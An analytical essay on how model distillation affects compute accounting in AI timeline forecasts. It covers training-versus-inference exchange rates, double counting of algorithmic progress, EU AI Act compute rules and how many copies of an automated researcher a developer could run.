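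In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), alleges that the companies extracted billions of tokens and that distillation was the core of their development strategy. For comparison, DeepSeek's whole training set for the models it distilled from R1 held 4.3 billion tokens. The agencies also allege that DeepSeek used American outputs to train V3 and R1. If so, DeepSeek's published costs leave out some work that its American competitors paid for.

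China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a common practice that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times.

Chinese developers' use of American models' outputs as training data is well documented. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents and other records for an investigation that AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 examples in two languages and used them to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model.

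An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. If the official is right, better protection against distillation could noticeably delay cheap Chinese versions of new abilities. It would do little to stop the copying of older abilities, because anyone can already download R1 and other capable reasoning models and use them as teachers.

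## Training and runtime budgets in timeline forecasts

Many forecasters predict when AI will match human workers by estimating how much training compute such a system needs and when a developer will be able to afford it. Distillation complicates this because the developer runs one model to train another. The teacher model uses inference compute to write reasoning traces, but the developer pays for them once and keeps the benefit, as with training compute. A forecaster with separate budgets for training and running models can easily count this compute twice or leave it out.

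### Four forecasting models

In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated when a developer could afford to train an AI system that would transform the economy. Her "biological anchors" mostly start from the brain. She supposed that the system would do about as much arithmetic per second as a human brain, or somewhat more, and worked out the cost of training from that:

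training compute = operations per second × seconds of experience per training example × number of examples

Runtime compute is therefore only an input to the estimate of training compute. There is good reason not to treat it as a separate obstacle, since the chips needed for a large training run can also run many copies of the system. For example, a training run of 10³⁰ operations over 100 days needs enough chips to run about 12 million copies of a system that uses 10¹⁶ operations per second. But if every task takes a thousand times as much thinking, the same chips can do only as much work as 12,000 copies would do at the original amount of thinking per task.

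Cotra's formula has no term for a teacher model that generates the training examples. A forecaster could add the teacher's compute to the training requirement, or leave it out and count the teacher's effect as algorithmic progress, which Cotra projected separately.

In Tom Davidson's takeoff model (2023), AI takes over a task only when someone has done a large enough training run and there is enough compute to run the resulting model. Extra runtime compute can make up for some missing training, up to a limit. The takeoff model can therefore represent an AI that is able to do a job but too expensive to use widely. It also has better software reduce both requirements over time, and a forecaster could easily include distillation there. Compute for generating training data doesn't serve customers, so it belongs with training or software research.

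GATE (2025), Epoch AI's model of automation and economic growth, divides a growing stock of chips between training AI workers and running them. Training determines which tasks AI can do, and running determines how much of the work it does. A forecaster should count chips used to generate reasoning traces for distillation as training, even though they are running a model, because nobody consumes the traces as goods or services. Counting them as running would overstate economic output.

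The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, relies on a single quantity called effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast when effective compute will be high enough for an "Automated Coder", an AI that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using for coding. They originally set the required level from METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. They have since added two methods, based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI already speeds up those companies' engineers.

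The definition of an Automated Coder partly accounts for running costs, since no company would make that choice for a coder it could afford to use on only a few tasks. Revenue and speedup also depend on price. A cheap distilled model could raise both without improving on the best available ability, which would make the Automated Coder look closer than it is. When estimating effective compute, forecasters can count the compute used to generate data as extra training or as a better algorithm, but they should not count it as both.

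### What extra thinking is worth in training

To combine the two budgets, a forecaster needs to know how much extra inference compute replaces a given amount of training compute at equal performance. Researchers usually express this exchange rate in orders of magnitude.

Andy Jones measured the trade-off between training and runtime search in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). He trained programs like AlphaZero to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board, and varied the network size, the amount of training and the amount of search before each move. With ten times as much training, a program could reach the same strength with about one-fifteenth of the search.

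In 2023, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI repeated and extended this work, and found that the trade-off between training and search changes with skill. Among weak players, it took about 40 times as much search to replace a tenfold increase in training. Among strong players, a 40-fold increase in training replaced only about a 13-fold increase in search. The trade-off disappeared close to perfect play, because larger networks still needed a minimum amount of search to reach that level.

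For language models, they expected that most tasks would need 10 to 100 times as much inference to make up for ten times less training. The range is widest when a computer can check answers with little computation, because a model can then make a huge number of attempts. They had seen this only in programming and formal mathematics. The range is narrower than usual for tasks that depend on particular facts. Each technique typically covers about one order of magnitude, and they thought combinations could save two or three.

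Ord used both studies for his rule of thumb in the essay for Forethought:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

The studies gave him a range of 0.5 to 1, so the 0.7 is a summary of earlier evidence and not a new measurement.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026) gives more recent data in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, written during a fellowship with the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He grouped models by training compute and compared the best ten in each group. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. The counts differ by a factor of 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, though he describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude.

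| Source | Task | Training compute saved | Extra inference needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | Hex | 10× | 15× |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | Most language tasks | 10× | 10–100× |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | Step-by-step reasoning | 100× | 100–1,000× |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | Programs and proofs that a computer can check | 1,000–10,000× | 100,000–1,000,000× |
| Ord's rule | General | 10× | 27× |
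| Ruiloba Portilla | GPQA Diamond | 10× | 14× (in tokens) |

The agreement between the last two rows is less impressive than it looks. A model with a tenth of the training compute is usually smaller, so it uses fewer operations per token. If it has about a third of the parameters, as the standard rule for efficient training implies, the 14-fold difference in tokens is only about a 4.5-fold difference in operations. The groups also mix models of different ages. Some of the smaller ones were probably distilled from larger models, which would reduce the number of tokens they need and make thinking look like a better substitute for training than it is.

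OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, released on the same day, allow a cleaner comparison. The larger model took nine times as much training compute as the smaller one. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model gained about five times as much per additional token. On tau2-bench, which tests conversations that require tools, the smaller model gained more. The larger model's advantage tended to be greater on harder benchmarks, so a single exchange rate may be most misleading for the difficult work that matters most in these forecasts.

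Scores also stopped rising beyond some number of tokens in every period Ruiloba Portilla examined. Ord had suggested that a model trained with 10²⁴ operations might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times as much inference. His own rule gives a slightly smaller gain, equivalent to training with about 6 × 10²⁶ operations, and the model would achieve it only if it could make use of that much inference.

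### Why developers might spend similar amounts on both

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* uses the exchange rate to work out how a developer should divide its compute. Let T be the compute for training a model and I the compute for all the answers it will ever give. Suppose that a developer can cut training by β orders of magnitude, at equal performance, by raising inference by α orders of magnitude. If the developer moves a distance t in that direction, the total becomes:

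total compute = T × 10^(−βt) + I × 10^(αt)

If T and I are already the cheapest combination, a very small move in either direction leaves the total unchanged. The slope at t = 0 must then be zero, which means:

α × I = β × T

training's share of the total = α / (α + β)

If a tenfold increase in training can replace a tenfold increase in inference, α equals β and the best split is half and half. A developer that uses 1 unit for training and 100 for inference could then switch to 10 units for each, reducing the total from 101 to 20. Ord's rule corresponds to α = 1 and β = 0.7, so training should get about 59%. If replacing a tenfold increase in training took 100 times as much inference, training should get two-thirds. The best split would reach ten to one in favor of training only if that replacement took ten billion times as much inference.

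The result fits a rough calculation from public figures. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Large models of the time trained on about ten trillion tokens, and training on a token takes three times as much compute as generating one, so training a model took as much compute as generating about 30 trillion tokens.

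The derivation assumes that the developer can still trade training compute against inference compute near its current position and knows in advance how much people will use the model. It also treats all operations as equally expensive, although memory limits can make inference more costly. If a developer has already done everything it can to save inference compute, popular models may use far more compute in deployment than in training, as Ord believes they usually do. Developers have moved in that direction, and Ruiloba Portilla found that models have shrunk by about 42% a year relative to the size that would minimise training compute.

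Compute for generating training data belongs in the training budget, T, because the developer pays for it once, however many people use the model. A developer that counted it in the runtime budget, I, would overestimate the cost of serving customers and could spend too much on reducing inference compute.

### How distillation changes the trade-off

On a chart of training compute against inference compute, the combinations that give the same performance form a curve. A developer who trains a model less and lets it think longer moves along this curve. Distillation can shift the curve, so that a student with the same training compute needs less thinking to reach the same performance. Someone has to pay for the teacher, but that cost doesn't rise with each answer the student gives.

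Suppose a model needs 1,000 times its normal inference to do a job. By Ord's rule, those three orders of magnitude of inference are equivalent to 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 orders of magnitude of training. If distillation makes half of this gain permanent, the other 1.05 must still come from extra inference, which takes 1.05 / 0.7 = 1.5 orders of magnitude. The runtime multiple falls from 1,000 to about 32.

The 0.7 cancels out of this calculation, so the answer would be the same at any constant exchange rate. What matters is the share that becomes permanent:

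remaining multiple = original multiple^(1 − permanent share)

| Share of the gain made permanent | Runtime multiple | Hourly cost if the model costs $1 without extra thinking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | $1,000 |
| A quarter | 178 | $178 |
| Half | 32 | $32 |
| Three-quarters | 5.6 | $5.60 |

The system would need to keep about 31% of the gain to cost less than an engineer at $120 an hour. This assumes that the student is no larger than the original model and that keeping half the gain on one task means keeping half on others. Earlier results give reasons to doubt both assumptions, since small students keep much more of their teachers' ability in contest mathematics than in tool use.

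There is no good measurement of the permanent share. As a rough indication, GPT-5.2 needed almost nine times fewer tokens than o4-mini to reach the same FrontierMath score, which would be about 31% of a thousandfold multiple on a log scale. But the cost fell only threefold, which would be 16%, and distillation may not have caused either change.

A developer could instead keep using 1,000 times the inference and attempt harder tasks. If the improved model benefits from long thinking as much as the original did, its total gain is 1.05 + 2.1 = 3.15 orders of magnitude. This total depends on the amplification cycle working at least once more. A student model trained to reason briefly might do the original job with little inference but gain less than the original did from another thousandfold increase in thinking.

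### Leaving out the teacher

A distilled model's compute figure is lowest when it counts only the model's own training. In a 2025 essay written with Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher, although DistilBERT's training method required a teacher.

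By the earlier cost estimates, counting only DeepSeek's seven-billion-parameter student would also leave out more than four-fifths of the combined cost of the student, the teacher and the training data.

A forecast of when an ability will first appear has to include the cost of building the teacher, because no cheap student can exist until the teacher does. If the forecaster estimates that date from student models, the estimated budget will be too low and the date too early. For a forecast of when a second company can offer the same ability, only the cost of getting the teacher's outputs matters, since the teacher already exists.

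Generating the training data can also take a significant amount of compute. By the usual approximations, R1 used about 74 billion operations to generate each token, and training the seven-billion-parameter student on that token three times took about 126 billion. Generating the data would therefore have taken about 60% as much compute as training on it if DeepSeek had kept every trace, and nearly six times as much if it had kept one in ten. Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 used the equivalent of about 25% of that model's pretraining compute, although it considers phi-4 an extreme case. Epoch's public estimates of models' training compute exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data.

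### Counting distillation again as algorithmic progress

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Researchers make such estimates by comparing models' abilities with their training compute, so anything that raises ability without adding to the recorded compute looks like a better algorithm. Distillation has this effect when researchers leave the teacher's compute out of the student's total.

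Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how an AI company probably calculates its gains in algorithmic efficiency. The company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, then works out that its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ to do as well. It concludes that its algorithms have become about 3.3 times more efficient. If the new model also learned from a teacher that took another 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train and run, counting those operations reduces the gain to 1.4-fold.

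Davidson is concerned about a different bias. Some methods work better at larger scale, so part of the measured gain depends on the company having tripled its compute. In his example, the 2026 methods would be only 2.5 times as efficient at the 2025 scale. This matters for forecasts in which AI improves its own software while the number of chips stays nearly fixed. If past efficiency gains relied on ever larger teacher models, those forecasts would be too optimistic for a similar reason.

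A forecaster who takes the sixfold trend and then adds a separate factor for distillation makes the opposite mistake, because the trend already includes some distillation. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency sixfold, so effective compute grows 30-fold. An increase of 4.5 orders of magnitude then takes about three years. Adding another factor of two a year for distillation shortens that to two and a half years, but the six-month difference would come from double counting.

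Longer thinking can cause the same problem. Benchmark scores usually reflect any thinking the model did, but estimates of training compute leave it out. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of general ability has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. If a forecaster extends that faster trend and adds Ord's 0.7 for future inference, the forecast counts some of the benefit of thinking twice.

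The price declines that Gundlach and colleagues estimate can't simply be multiplied by the sixfold figure either. Their threefold annual gain is in the cost of running models at a given ability, while the sixfold gain is in the compute needed to train them, and a better small student model can improve both at once.

### What the Claude figures leave open

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on how well successive Claude models predict text after pretraining. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new performance records. Kaplan attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress.

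*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) relays a clarification from Twitter that the total includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. It is less clear whether Anthropic counts the compute used for a larger teacher toward a smaller model's total. In a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Claude Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the larger Mythos 5. If he is right and the total excludes Mythos's compute, another company could not build the same model with 10²⁶ operations unless it had a similar teacher. Forecasts of how soon smaller companies will catch up depend heavily on this.

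Kaplan's data show that a lot of progress happened after pretraining. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 were almost equally good at predicting text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored lower, at 137 to o3's 149. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's data the same way. He attributes the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 almost entirely to reasoning and later training, apart from GPT-4.5's larger size.

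Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's prediction error on a fixed set of its own code has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than before. Radar Digital reports that measures of ability have not accelerated to match, and Ord suspects that the sudden change may be a measurement error. Until the cause is known, forecasters have little basis for dividing recent algorithmic progress among better pretraining, distillation and longer thinking.

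### How European law counts training data

Legal definitions of training compute follow different rules again. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. An annex to the European Commission's guidelines for model providers (2025) explains how to calculate the total.

A provider must count the compute used to generate synthetic data, including examples it discards, unless the data are publicly accessible. If a model generates 100 samples and the provider trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because a provider may be unable to tell it from other public text. The provider also need not count the compute used to train a teacher model for distillation.

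Earlier that year, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, had recommended that regulators allow for a compute saving of up to about tenfold when a model learns from another. A student trained with 2 × 10²⁴ operations could then count as having used 2 × 10²⁵, above the EU threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, the same student would stay below the threshold unless generating its private training data took another 8 × 10²⁴ operations.

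The legal total is therefore a poor input for a forecast. The table compares it with Epoch AI's estimates and with what a forecaster needs to count:

| Compute | Epoch AI's estimates | EU guidelines | Forecast of the first capable system | Forecast of a later copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generating private data | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generating data that is already public | No | No | Yes | No |
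| Training the teacher | No | No | Yes | No, if the teacher is available |

### Which parts of a forecast move

Distillation affects three outputs of a forecast in different ways. The affordability argument has five premises: (1) a costly system can do the task and someone can select its useful outputs, (2) a cheaper student keeps enough of the ability, (3) the student costs less per solved task, (4) the process can be repeated, and (5) all this happens quickly.

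| Output | Effect of distillation | Premises it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Date of first capability | None from one round of copying, earlier if repeated rounds raise the best available ability | 1 and 4 |
| Date of affordability | Earlier | 1, 2, 3 and 5 |
| Number of copies at launch | Higher if the developer distils the system before launch | 1, 2, 3 and 5 |

The date when a capability first appears changes the least. Copying an ability into a smaller model can't bring that date forward. Extra thinking at runtime can bring it forward, because a developer may be able to demonstrate human-level work, at a very high price per task, with a model that would otherwise need more training. Distillation would bring the date forward further only if each round gave the next model a better starting point.

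The date when the system becomes affordable moves more. In the earlier illustration, a system that costs $1,000 an hour at launch undercuts a $120-an-hour engineer after about 11 to 16 months if costs fall five- to tenfold a year. If distillation makes half of the gain permanent immediately, the system costs $32 an hour and undercuts the engineer at launch. A forecaster can't also apply the full five- to tenfold annual fall to the $32, because past price falls already include the effect of distillation.

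The same arithmetic applies to the number of copies. Chips that could run a million copies without extra thinking could run about 1,000 if each used a thousand times the compute, or 32,000 if distillation made half the gain permanent. A developer that launches the undistilled version first will still have only 1,000 copies at launch. To have 32,000 on the first day, it must wait for the distilled student, which makes the launch later and more abrupt.

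Distillation's effect on the number of copies a company can run could matter most in the shortest forecasts. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. By this they mean roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. The company that built it would be its first user, so the public price would hardly matter, and the company might accept a very high running cost to speed up its own research. Its chips would still limit how many automated researchers it could run, but in the illustration, distillation would let it run about 32 times as many.
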